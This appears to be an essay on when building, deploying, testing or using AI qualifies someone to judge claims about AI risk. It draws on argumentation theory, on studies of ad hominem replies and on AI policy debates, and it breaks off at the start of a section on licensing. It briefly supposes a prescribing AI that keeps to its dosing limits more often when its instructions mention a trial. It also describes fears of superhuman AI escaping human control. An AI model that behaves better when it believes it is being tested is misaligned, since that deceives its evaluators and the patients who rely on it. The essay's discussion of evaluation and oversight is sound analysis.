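# When hands-on experience is needed to judge claims about AI risk

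## The objection and the terms needed to judge it

Debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) range from fraud committed with today's chatbots to the possibility that future systems escape human control and kill everyone. People on every side question one another's qualifications to speak. A common objection is that someone who has never built or run an advanced AI system cannot judge what such a system will do.

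In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it a "simple fact" that the people terrified of AGI "are rarely the people who actually build AI models", as jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as a person. LeCun's objection implies that the people who build AI are better judges of its risks. His claim about who is afraid is open to dispute, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on the methods behind modern AI, had both voiced such fears by the end of May that year. Even if the claim were right, the inference that builders are better judges would still need a defence.

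LeCun offered something like a defence in Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, where he compared AI to the jet engine. Anybody can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he argued, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise. That is a good reason to trust engineers on whether a known fault has a fix, but a weaker reason to ignore a passenger who asks whether anyone has tested the engine, because a person with no engineering skill can still be right that nobody has.

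### Who raises the objection, and against whom

Working engineers raise this objection against commentators. One example is an unsigned blog post, *How Non‑Experts Took Over the AI Conversation (and Why It’s a Problem)*, whose writer builds products that use language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text). The post describes the writer's online quarrel with a marketer who had claimed that making models bigger does not make them more reliable. It advises anyone unsure whom to trust to look for the people who ship products and get the call when something breaks.

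In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the data-software company Palantir, made a similar charge against the AI companies. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, reported his view that predictions of AI ending humanity have "no rooting in a technical reality" and come from an ideology that has taken hold among the companies' researchers. Those researchers train some of the most capable models in the world, so they can hardly lack hands-on experience. Sankar's better point is that the fears go back to the early 2000s, when nobody could have learned them from building systems that did not yet exist. But a researcher might have picked up the fear from a book and later found grounds for it at work.

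People who warn about AI also rely on the authority of those who build it. That same month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that it and his earlier employer OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Coxon is an insider, which here means someone who works, or recently worked, at a company that builds the most capable models. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book-length version of this warning in 2014. Journalists still treated it as news, and the magazine complained that their reasoning about the people making the technology was "surely they know best". Prospect also allowed that Coxon's posts may have been a last straw after a long build-up of public unease, so his job need not explain all of the attention. The article quotes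 the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. According to the article, reporters believe industry figures whether they promise wonders or predict extinction, but ignore outside critics or label them sceptics.

Users usually phrase the objection as "you tried the wrong model". The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted an early version by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. When Mollick asked his audiences, almost everyone said they had used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost no one had used GPT-4, the stronger model at the time. He thought this explained why AI excited a small minority and left everyone else indifferent. Andrej Karpathy, who was on OpenAI's founding team, made much the same complaint in April 2026 about people who based their opinion of AI on a free chatbot they had tried the year before.

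Critics have grown tired of this objection. In *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, Glyph (2026) forbids anyone who wants a discussion to tell him to "just" use a better model, a newer version or a cleverer prompt. He has a point, because companies release new models every few months. If a defender of AI can answer each criticism by pointing to the latest model, no critic ever qualifies to judge AI. The defender may still be right about a particular criticism, since a newer model may easily do what a critic says an older one cannot.

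Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had by 2022 spent some two decades working on AI risk. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that celebrated talents from other fields "probably do not know where the real difficulties are" and cannot tell good work from bad. He added that reading his essay would not make anyone a core researcher in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, and that only someone able to write the essay unprompted would be his peer. This demands experience, or at least a rare cast of mind, but a person could meet the demand without ever having trained a model. It is also an odd demand by the standards of other fields, since climate scientists are not expected to have discovered global warming unaided.

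Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree most sharply about what experience can teach. LeCun's example is airliners, which became safe through decades of fine-tuning. Yudkowsky accepts that people normally learn this way. A bright newcomer tries something, fails, and eventually becomes a cynical veteran who warns the next newcomer. But he fears that the first serious failure of a superhuman AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. If he is right, nobody has the experience that matters most, whether they build AI or criticize it.

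### Building, deploying, testing and using

"Experience" in these quarrels can mean any of four activities, and a person may have years of one and none of the others.

Building means training a model, which involves choosing the data, running the computation that sets the model's internal numbers, and then training it further to behave as its makers want. A builder sees abilities and faults appear during this process, as well as failed attempts and versions the company never releases. Much of this is inside information, meaning facts that only a company's staff, or people it admits, can see.

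Deploying means running a finished model for other people, usually as part of a product. The deployer sees how the model fails across many ordinary requests and which precautions catch the failures. *How Non‑Experts Took Over the AI Conversation* mentions rate limits, logging, fallback procedures and incident response. But many deployers buy their model from another company and know little more than their customers about how it came to behave as it does.

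An outside tester examines someone else's model to find out what it can do and where it goes wrong. Testers see how a model behaves under deliberate pressure, which ordinary customers seldom apply, and they can run the same tests on rival companies' models. What they can learn depends heavily on how much access each company grants.

The most common kind of hands-on experience is using a model. Users can see how well it performs on work they know well enough to judge. A conveyancing solicitor, for example, may spot a bad contract clause that the model's own engineers would miss. But what users learn depends heavily on which model they used and for what task. Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode, which many people would expect to be the cleverest version, ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024, two years earlier. People who were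 unimpressed by voice mode in the spring of 2026 were right about the model they used, but that model was obsolete.

In the post Willison was discussing, Karpathy gave a technical reason why the task matters. Companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass some check. Programming suits this method because a computer can run the code and test whether it works. No such automatic check exists for a good essay or sound advice. Programming tools also earn more from business customers, so the companies assign more people to them. Karpathy concluded that the person laughing at the voice mode's blunders and the programmer watching a model restructure a whole codebase in an hour are both reporting accurately. Each goes wrong by generalising, as the casual user tends to underrate what the best systems do with code, and the programmer may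 assume that progress has been just as quick everywhere else.

### How few people could meet a demand for building experience

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now. Very few organisations train them, in large part because of the cost. Fortune (2025) put spending on computing hardware and the energy to run it at hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2023 jai referred to "all three leading AI labs", meaning OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A broader count today would include Meta, xAI and the strongest Chinese developers, and would probably still stop at about a dozen. Even inside these companies, most of the lawyers, salespeople and product managers have never trained a model.

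The force of the objection depends largely on what "build AI models" means. A student can train a small model on a laptop in an afternoon. If that counts, the number of builders is enormous, and being one is little evidence of understanding the most powerful systems. If only frontier models count, the only builders are a fraction of the staff at a few firms. Anyone who raises the objection should have to use one meaning throughout, because it is easy to invoke the prestige of the small group while citing the size of the large one.

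The strict reading would exclude most academics in the field, including many who agree with LeCun, because few universities could pay to train a frontier model. Fortune reported in March 2025 that a majority of academics in the field appeared to share his doubt that making language models larger will lead to human-level AI. According to The Decoder, LeCun has also told students who want to build the next generation of AI not to work on large language models, partly because he thinks big companies already dominate that area. Students who followed this advice would never gain the experience that the strict reading of his 2023 sentence requires.

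If only people who build AI may judge claims about its risks, legislators are also excluded, and parliaments would have to leave the rules to employees of the companies those rules are supposed to bind. The journalist Alan Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, argues that the technology is moving too fast for the industry's own leaders to understand, let alone lawmakers.

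LeCun himself does not apply the building test to every question. Fortune (2026) reported that when it came to predictions that AI will wipe out entry-level office jobs, he advised people to ignore the heads of AI companies, who have products to sell, and listen to economists. Hardly any economist has trained a frontier model. The two positions need not conflict, because the effect of a technology on employment is a question in economics, but the kind of experience worth asking for then depends on the claim.

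A test that almost everyone fails can still be fair. Very few people can perform brain surgery, and a patient is right to want one of them to operate. But because so few people pass the building test, applying it wrongly does more harm, and anyone who insists on it should explain why judging the particular claim requires a builder's knowledge.

### Testimony, argument, expertise and ad hominem

Giving that account takes four ordinary words, used a little more strictly than usual.

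Testimony is a statement that a speaker asks others to believe because of who the speaker is. For example, a pharmacist tells a customer not to take two medicines together, and the customer follows the advice without asking about the chemistry.

An argument comes with reasons that the hearer can check. If a friend says that a shop is shut and points to the opening hours on the door, it no longer matters whether the friend is honest or has ever worked in a shop.

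Expertise is the ability to reliably answer questions in a field correctly when most people could not. A piano tuner hears that a string is flat when the owner hears nothing wrong. This ability is limited to the field, so the tuner may have no idea what the piano would sell for at auction.

An ad hominem reply (Latin for "to the person") attacks the speaker instead of the claim. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that her front tyre is flat, and she answers that he has never held a driving licence. Her reply is a fallacy, because anyone can see a flat tyre. If he had said that her car handles badly on the motorway, his lack of a licence would be somewhat relevant, and she could fairly ask how he knows.

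Speakers on AI risk often mix testimony with argument. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was quoted in September 2026 as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. A figure given without reasons is testimony, and listeners have to judge it partly by his job. *AGI Ruin* consists largely of numbered reasons, which a patient reader can examine regardless of what Yudkowsky has built. Near the end, however, he appeals to his own rare ability to see the problem, and there he is asking readers to trust him.

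The blog post about the marketer mixes testimony with published evidence. Its author says he works with language models daily, which is an appeal to testimony. But he answers the claim that larger models are no more reliable by citing papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which the marketer could also have read. Experience may have helped him find or understand the papers, but they support his point equally well when cited by someone who has never shipped a product.

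Hardly anyone has time to check the arguments about AI risk for themselves. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a post written for people who worry about AI systems with the wrong goals, notes that most people defer to some extent to those they consider experts, and calls this reasonable for a newcomer. Anyone who defers to a speaker has good reason to ask what the speaker has done, and "have you ever built one?" can be a sensible way to ask.

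A fair judge of the objection first asks whether it targets the speaker's reasons, the speaker's testimony, or the speaker's right to take part at all. The judge then works out what evidence the speaker's claim needs, and whether building, deploying, testing or using AI systems would supply it. If it would, the judge also asks whether people with that experience have judged well, and how much their salaries, shares and loyalties should reduce the weight of what they say.

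## What the objection attacks: the argument, the testimony or the right to speak

Someone who tells a speaker "you have never built one" may doubt his word, want to avoid dealing with his reasons, or want him to stop talking. Argumentation theorists, who study how people give and criticise reasons, have developed fairly precise ways to tell these cases apart, mostly using examples unrelated to AI.

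### Questioning a speaker who asks to be believed

In *On a Razor's Edge*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2014) analyzes arguments that support a claim by pointing out that an expert has made it. He gives such an argument three premises: a person is an expert in some subject, the claim belongs to that subject, and the person asserts the claim. A listener may then accept the claim for the time being. Logic textbooks used to treat this kind of argument as a fallacy. Walton considers it reasonable but defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it. For example, a patient reasons well when she takes the dose her doctor names, but she should stop if she learns that the doctor was reading someone else's notes.

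Walton attaches six critical questions to the scheme:

1. Expertise: how credible is this person as an expert?
2. Field: does the claim belong to the field in which the person is an expert?
3. Opinion: what did the person actually say that implies the claim?
4. Trustworthiness: is the person personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does the claim fit what other experts say?
6. Backup evidence: does the person have evidence for it?

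Under the first question he lists narrower ones, about whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious.

Suppose a conference speaker announces that AI will kill everyone by 2040 and gives no reasons. "Have you ever built one?" is a version of the expertise question or the field question. The audience has only the speaker's word for the claim, so it may ask what he knows and how he came to know it. An engineer who announces that there is no danger, also without giving reasons, has to answer the same questions. He may know a great deal about training models, but whether governments will keep them under control is at least partly a question for another field.

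The burden of proof also matters. In 2001 the argumentation researcher Chris Reed asked Walton whether a diagram of an argument could show the critical questions as statements. Walton could not see how, because some questions defeat an argument as soon as they are asked, while others have no effect until the questioner supports them with evidence. He and Thomas Gordon eventually worked out an answer, which went into Carneades, a computer program for modelling arguments. In Carneades, anyone who relies on an expert must produce backup evidence on request, or the argument fails. An accusation that the expert is unreliable has no effect until the accuser supports it.

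A listener may therefore ask a speaker about his experience and his evidence without proving anything first. A listener who says that the speaker is only trying to sell a book has to offer some evidence of it. The statement "You have never built one" is also a factual claim, and whoever makes it should check it first. It would be false if said to Geoffrey Hinton, for example, who has built neural networks.

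Showing that a speaker lacks relevant experience can remove the support his testimony gave a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished reasons to think a claim false from reasons to stop relying on a particular piece of support for it. In his example, someone sees an object that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The object's appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red, but it may still be red. If LeCun was right that the people who fear AGI are rarely the people who build AI, listeners have some reason to discount the fear as evidence, but no new reason to think AI is safe.

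Mizrahi thinks Walton is still too generous to experts. According to Walton, Mizrahi cites studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance, and concludes that arguing something is true because an expert says so is a fallacy. Walton answers that Mizrahi is attacking the bare form, "an expert says it, therefore it is true", which leaves out the other premises and the critical questions. That defends the scheme well, but if the experts in some field do little better than chance, asking them Walton's questions will mostly show that their testimony is weak evidence.

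### When the speaker gives reasons

Walton (2012), in *Appeals to authority*, describes the personal attack and the appeal to an expert as opposites, because the first uses a person's credibility to lower the standing of a claim and the second uses it to raise it. He contrasts both with objective evidence, such as the results of an experiment. Attacking a speaker's credibility does not weaken a claim that never depended on it.

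Walton distinguishes several types of ad hominem argument. In an abusive attack, the critic alleges that the speaker has a bad character or a poor mind. In a circumstantial attack, the critic points to a clash between what the speaker says and does, such as calling AI development reckless and then taking a job at an AI company. In a bias attack, the critic alleges that the speaker has something to gain. Other authors use the labels differently. A group of researchers in Amsterdam, for example, calls attacks on motive "circumstantial" and the charge of inconsistency *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Under either scheme, "you have never built one" is closest to the abusive type, even when said politely, because it is a charge of ignorance.

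Walton's own test case shows how little such an allegation can matter. In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum paid seven million dollars for a supposedly ancient Greek kouros, a statue of a standing youth. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that magnesium had leached out of the marble's surface. He concluded that this took many centuries, so no forger could have made the statue. The marine chemist Miriam Kastner then produced the same change in a laboratory, which undermined his conclusion regardless of how much she knew about sculpture. A simpler problem was that the statue's papers included a letter dated 1952 with a postcode that did not exist until 1972.

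Someone who has never carved marble can still see that the postcode in that letter is wrong. A dealer who replied "you have never made a statue" would not have made the postcode any less damaging. The museum now labels the statue "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

Some claims about AI can be judged without hands-on experience. Suppose a company promises to publish its safety tests before it releases a model, and a retired bus driver notices that the report is dated after the release. He is right about the dates even though he couldn't train a model himself.

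The objection still often persuades people in such cases because it looks like a proper question. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes a disguised abusive attack that imitates a legitimate challenge to someone's authority. The first speaker knows the subject but never asks anyone to rely on his expertise, and the second replies as though he had. An audience that doesn't notice this will think the second speaker has exposed a real fault in what the first one said.

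### Why a checked argument makes the arguer matter less

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a slogan for the general point, which is that argument screens off authority. He pictures a chain with three links. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it. Experts see the evidence and come to believe the claim. A listener who knows only what the experts believe can reason backwards along the chain, from their belief to the probable existence of evidence, and from there to the probable truth of the claim. A listener who has examined the evidence already has the middle link, and learns almost nothing more from hearing who else has looked at it. In the notation of probability theory, where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B:

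P(claim | evidence, expert belief) = P(claim | evidence)

He gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it is running, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent, a tenth of 90. If they then see the sprinkler running, they should raise it to 90 per cent. Knowing that it is night no longer affects the estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

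The equation holds only for a listener who can judge the evidence. Yudkowsky says so himself, since a technical argument is just noise to a person who cannot follow it. A member of parliament who receives forty pages on how a company trained its model may be unable to use the evidence in them. The experts' belief is then still her best clue to the truth, and she has good reason to ask what it rests on, which makes "Have you built one?" a sensible question again.

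Yudkowsky also concedes that experienced people are more likely to know of evidence against a claim, which a newcomer may leave out without noticing. He accepts, too, that some steps in an argument depend on judgement that took someone thirty years to form. He would therefore trust E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on probability, slightly more than himself if both made the same statement about probability. But he has also found an error in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong.

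The chain also assumes that the listener has seen the evidence that persuaded the expert, which is often untrue when the expert is an insider. A researcher may become alarmed by unreleased test results but defend her alarm in public with published papers, because they are all she is allowed to discuss. A reader who checks the papers and finds them weak has refuted her public case, but has learned much less about whether she is right to be alarmed.

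How much a listener can check also affects whether personal questions are worth asking. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) describes the philosopher John Hardwig's bleak view that laypeople can usually check an expert only by asking another expert. Hardwig made an exception for questions about an expert's honesty, motives and loyalty to colleagues. He thought these more admissible from laypeople than from the expert's peers, because peers can test the claim itself. On that view, comparing two engineers' CVs is useful to a legislator listening to them, but wastes the engineers' own time if they have the same model in front of them.

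Other philosophers are more hopeful about laypeople. According to the same paper, Scott Brewer points out that anyone can notice when an expert contradicts himself, and Alvin Goldman suggests watching how well each side deals with counter-arguments. A listener can notice when an engineer responds to the same question three times by talking about his career. But practised debaters will do well on Goldman's test whether or not they are right.

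### The right to take part

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics, which treats an argument as an attempt by two parties to settle a disagreement on its merits. It has ten rules for doing this and counts any breach as a fallacy. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) calls the first the Freedom Rule: neither party may stop the other from putting forward a standpoint or doubting one. The rule exists because if one party cannot say what he thinks or doubts, the disagreement never comes into the open and nobody can settle it.

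*The conventional validity of the pragma-dialectical freedom rule* (2002) treats a personal attack as one way to break the freedom rule, because it eliminates the opponent as a serious partner in the discussion. "People who have never built these systems should stay out of this" has that effect, since it invites the audience to ignore whatever the speaker says next, including good reasons he has not yet given. A question about his grounds for one particular claim, however, leaves him free to answer and continue.

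A remark like this is a more serious breach when it comes from someone with more power. The target can usually keep talking, and a stranger's sneer on social media stops very few people. But the same remark from the chair of a meeting, or from an editor deciding whom to publish, can end someone's part in the discussion.

The Freedom Rule protects doubt as well as opinion. Under the second rule, people who advance a standpoint must defend it if asked. An outsider who only asks whether a system is safe has not advanced a standpoint, and so needs no qualifications. The Freedom Rule also protects company staff, and telling one of them "You work for them, so you have no business in this debate" breaks it.

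People with experience must follow these rules too. Van Eemeren and Garssen give the example "You can take it from me that every war leads to another war". The speaker gives a personal guarantee when he should defend the claim. An engineer does the same if he says that he has built these systems and that people can take it from him that they are safe. If he does argue but only lists his achievements, he breaks a different rule, which requires arguments to be relevant to the claim.

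The argumentation theorist Jean Wagemans has combined this approach with Walton's. He thought Walton's questions useful but loosely organised, while the pragma-dialectical account was better organised but offered only one general question, whether an expert's saying something really indicates that it is true. In his combined version, the stated reason for a claim is that a certain expert asserts it. That reason is supported by the person's expertise in the relevant field and by proof that the person said it. The argument also needs a link, usually unstated, from the expert's assertion to the acceptability of the claim. Three things support the link: the expert is personally reliable, can produce further evidence, and agrees with other experts.

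"You have never built one" challenges the speaker's expertise in the relevant field. "You own shares in the company" challenges his reliability, and so the link between his expertise and the truth of what he says. Both objections are relevant only if someone has given "an expert says so" as a reason. Wagemans argues that when experts state an opinion without using their expertise to support it, their expertise is irrelevant to assessing the opinion. Listeners may still be more inclined to believe them, but he regards that as a matter for psychologists. In practice, it is harder to separate an expert's opinion from an appeal to his expertise. A broadcaster who captions a speaker "AI researcher" makes that appeal for him, whether he wants it or not.

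### How people react to personal attacks

van Eemeren and his colleagues also tested whether people without training in argumentation share these standards. *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998) reports the first experiment. The researchers gave 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils, mostly aged 16 or 17, a set of 48 short dialogues. In each one a first speaker gave an opinion and a reason, and a second speaker replied. The pupils rated the reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Thirty-six of the replies were ad hominem fallacies and twelve were sound.

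One of the dialogues closely resembles the objection about AI. A speaker accuses a researcher of acting unethically by failing to tell patients what they would be exposed to. The researcher replies that the speaker is not a medical scientist and asks what he knows about medical ethics.

The fallacious replies averaged 3.75 and the sound ones 5.29. Direct attacks, including the one about the medical scientist, had the lowest average, 2.91. Attacks on motive averaged 3.9 and "you too" replies 4.45, slightly on the reasonable side of the midpoint. Pupils were strictest about scientific discussions and more lenient about politics and family quarrels, but they did not accept the direct attack in any of the three settings.

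The sound replies could be personal too, so people were not simply objecting to personal remarks. In one, a man asks to borrow a car, says his driving is fine, and is told that he damaged it both times he borrowed it before. His record was relevant because the subject was his driving. The Amsterdam group later ruled out another explanation, that people rate personal attacks lower only because the attacks are rude.

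The wider project ran from 1996 to 2008 and covered 24 kinds of fallacy. Van Eemeren and Garssen report that people rated every kind except "you too" below the midpoint, and that the group repeated some of the tests with Dutch, British, German, Spanish and Indonesian respondents. *The Confrontation Stage* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009) gives effect sizes for Indonesia of 0.28 for direct attacks, 0.16 for attacks on motive and 0.04 for "you too". A repeat of the Spanish study gave 0.29, 0.15 and 0.08, the same order as among the Dutch pupils.

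These findings support half of the distinction between testimony and argument. The speaker in the medical dialogue gave a reason, so the low rating shows what people think of the objection as a reply to an argument. The experiment did not include speakers who simply asked to be believed, and people might well find the objection reasonable as a reply to them.

An argument that people call unreasonable may still persuade them. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) measured persuasion directly in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They showed 439 American college students, and then 199 adults from across the United States, a series of scientific claims, each credited to a named researcher. The claims were invented or obscure, so that participants wouldn't already have firm opinions about them. One was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.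 Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a sentence attacking the study, the scientist or both. Participants rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale. The table shows the average drop in support after each kind of attack.

| What the extra sentence alleged | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
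| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four attacks all reduced support, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. The two attacks on competence had no significant effect in either group.

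Participants treated a conflict of interest as about as bad as a flaw in method, which is troubling. Without a control group, the foot-powder study cannot show that the powder did anything. If the scientist has worked as a paid consultant for the manufacturer, readers have a reason to examine the study more closely, but the consultancy does not make its method flawed. Perhaps participants did not understand the criticisms of method, though Barnes and colleagues doubt this, because other research has found that even adolescents can spot such flaws.

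Every scientist in the experiment had the title "Dr." and had done research on the subject, and no participant was told that a scientist had no experience of it at all. The weak effect of attacks on competence therefore doesn't show that "you have never built one" convinces few people. The experiment does suggest that mentioning a speaker's book deal would discredit a warning about AI more than mentioning his lack of engineering experience. Of these two charges, Walton's scheme requires the accuser to provide evidence only for the one about the book deal.

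### One objection, worded three ways

Suppose a hospital is considering buying an AI system that drafts prescriptions. One of the hospital's governors, a schoolteacher who has never trained a model, says she fears that the system behaves better in trials than it will on the wards. The supplier's engineer objects that she has never built such a system. Whether the objection is fair depends on what she said.

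She might have said that she has followed the subject for years and that the board should take her word for it. The engineer may then challenge her word, and a fair way to do so is to ask, "How do you know that about this system?" She can then mention testing or using such systems, or name someone else as her source, whereas "you have never built one" assumes that only building would count. If she has spent two years testing similar systems for a charity, she can say so. If she has only read about the problem, she should name what she read, so the board can judge that instead of her. She would be wrong to complain of an ad hominem attack, because she offered herself as the reason to believe the claim.

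The engineer should also be willing to ask the same question of a governor who has never built anything and thinks the system is wonderful. *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science* lists "questioning qualification" among the tactics people use to discredit those who speak publicly about health science, and notes that they typically question only one side's qualifications.

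Suppose she brings a published trial instead. The system kept to the dosing limits in 98 of 100 runs when its instructions mentioned a trial, and in 81 of 100 when they did not. Her career has no bearing on those figures, but the engineer may know something about them that she does not. He could say, "In my own tests, small changes of wording have moved results by that much. Did they try more than one wording?" His experience has given him a reason that the board can check, and she should look in the report for the answer. If the testers used only one wording, she should admit that the figures are weaker than she thought. He should admit that his explanation probably fails if they used twenty. If he cannot name anything in the trial that a builder would see and she has missed, he does not yet have an objection.

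If the other governors cannot follow this exchange, they will have to rely partly on the two people having it, and may fairly ask about the engineer's pay as well as the teacher's experience. Better still, they could ask an independent tester of such systems to read the trial.

Finally, she might make no claim and only ask whether anyone outside the company has repeated the trial. If the engineer replies that the board should leave such matters to people who have built these systems, he is attacking her right to speak, and his reply doesn't answer her question, however he words it. He could make a narrower request: "This afternoon we are choosing between two repairs to the software, and everyone there needs to read the code. Can we take your question at the full board tonight?" That request is fair because it excludes her from a task she cannot do and gives her a definite time to be heard.

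She can respond to the attack by saying that she is not asking anybody to take her word for anything, and then repeating her question. She should not list her qualifications, since that would concede that she needs some to ask it. The question has a yes-or-no answer, and the engineer is probably the person in the room most likely to know it.

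## Which claims about AI risk depend on experience

When a speaker asks listeners to take a claim on trust, or offers evidence they cannot follow, it makes sense to ask what hands-on experience the speaker has. The answer matters only if building, deploying, testing or using AI systems helps a person judge the claim, and how much it helps varies greatly between claims. Someone who has never trained a model is badly placed to say why a training run failed, but can judge as well as anyone whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is too high.

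### A three-part test

It is fair to require experience to judge a claim when the experience provides evidence about the claim, nobody can convey that evidence through reports or data, and the person who appeals to the experience can say what the evidence is.

Suppose a company reports that its new model cannot help an attacker break into computer networks, and an outside tester who has run such trials for years says the company's staff did not try hard enough. Her experience bears on the claim because she has seen how often a model that fails a task at first succeeds once someone words the request better or gives it the right software. She could share her records, but her sense of whether a failed attempt was a serious one is tacit knowledge, which she cannot fully put into words. She can also point out that the company never let the model run its own code, and that the models she has tested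 did much worse under that restriction. A reader without her background should hesitate to overrule her.

Demanding experience that yields no evidence on a claim only ranks people by status. For example, the tester might go on to say that criminals would use such a model mainly against hospitals. Her trials measured what models can do, but detectives and insurers know more than she does about whom criminals choose to attack.

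If someone with hands-on experience can share her evidence, listeners can judge the claim without having had her career. A careful reader can learn most of what she can from a full record of attempts and outcomes. Secrecy can make this kind of evidence look harder to share than it is. A company that keeps its test results private could publish them, and while it refuses, it has little right to complain that its critics haven't read them. A law could also force it to share them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers of the largest models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the internal numbers that training sets) on request.

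If someone who appeals to her experience cannot say what evidence it gave her, nobody can check whether that evidence exists. "You would understand if you had done this work" may be true, but a person who had learned nothing relevant could also say it.

A person can name her evidence without being able to pass it on, so a claim can meet the whole test. For example, a ship's pilot can say that he is watching the colour of the water over a sandbank, but a passenger who watches the same water still cannot tell how deep it is.

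Builders may be right more often than other people even about claims that fail the test, perhaps because they have thought about those claims for longer. If a claim fails the test, that means only that lack of experience is no reason to rule someone out as a judge of it.

Some demands for experience are justified. Dean Ball, who used to work on AI policy in the White House, wrote in *What Should Be Done* in June 2026 that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had any frontier AI experience. He cited the lack of technical staff as one reason to doubt that the administration would soon produce a good safety standard for new models. Writing such a standard means choosing tests that catch real faults and that a company cannot pass by luck, and people learn much of this by running tests. But they don't need to have built a frontier model. The government has its own body for testing models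 built by others, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though Ball says its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of that spring.

### What each kind of claim needs

Most claims in debates about AI risk belong to one of seven kinds.

| Kind of claim | Evidence it needs | Who has that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What current models do | Test results and records of use, for the model and task in question | Testers, deployers and users; only the company, if the model is unreleased |
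| How training shapes behaviour | Comparisons of models trained in different ways, including failed attempts | Builders at frontier companies; academics, for smaller models |
| What safeguards cost | Money, delay and lost usefulness, with and without the safeguard | Builders and deployers; customers, for the nuisance |
| Where capabilities are heading | Measurements over several years, spending plans, the record of past forecasts | Testers, forecasters and economists; builders see the next model early |
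| Whether people could control a system much abler than themselves | Theory, and experiments on weaker systems | Nobody directly; alignment and security researchers in part |
| What a law would do | The wording, the effects of similar laws, the incentives of companies | Lawyers, economists and regulators; companies, for the cost of complying |
| How much risk is acceptable | Estimates of harm and benefit, and a view of what matters | Specialists for the estimates; for the rest, everyone who would bear the risk |

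Experience matters most for claims about present models, training and safeguards, but each kind of claim requires different experience. A solicitor who spots a bad clause in a contract written by a model usually cannot say what in the model's training produced it. Few people outside the companies can. Hatheway (2026) says in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. An outsider who doubts what a company says about its training will often do better to ask for the data than to argue about who is qualified.

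People can easily confuse what models do now with what they will do next. Fist, Khan and colleagues separate the two in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, but consider it less clear how much such systems would speed up AI progress or whether they would pose severe risks. An engineer who watches a model write most of her code has first-hand evidence of the progress. But how much faster research would go depends on other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips, and an economist may know as much about those as she does.

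Nobody has yet run a system much more capable than people at everything. Experience with weaker systems helps in judging whether people could control such a system, but only to the extent that it will resemble the weaker ones. The two sides disagree about how close the resemblance will be.

Companies that train frontier models disagree about how to regulate them. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, much as it can with aircraft. A blueprint that OpenAI published the same month assigned CAISI to evaluate the most capable models but "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier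 told the US Senate that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of a licensing scheme, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). A legislator therefore can't settle this question just by asking the people who build the models. This doesn't prove that building them teaches nothing about regulation, since experts in a single field also disagree.

### A proposal to license training

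Advocates often combine several kinds of claim in one sentence, as in the proposal that frontier training runs should need a licence because companies cannot reliably detect dangerous capabilities before release.

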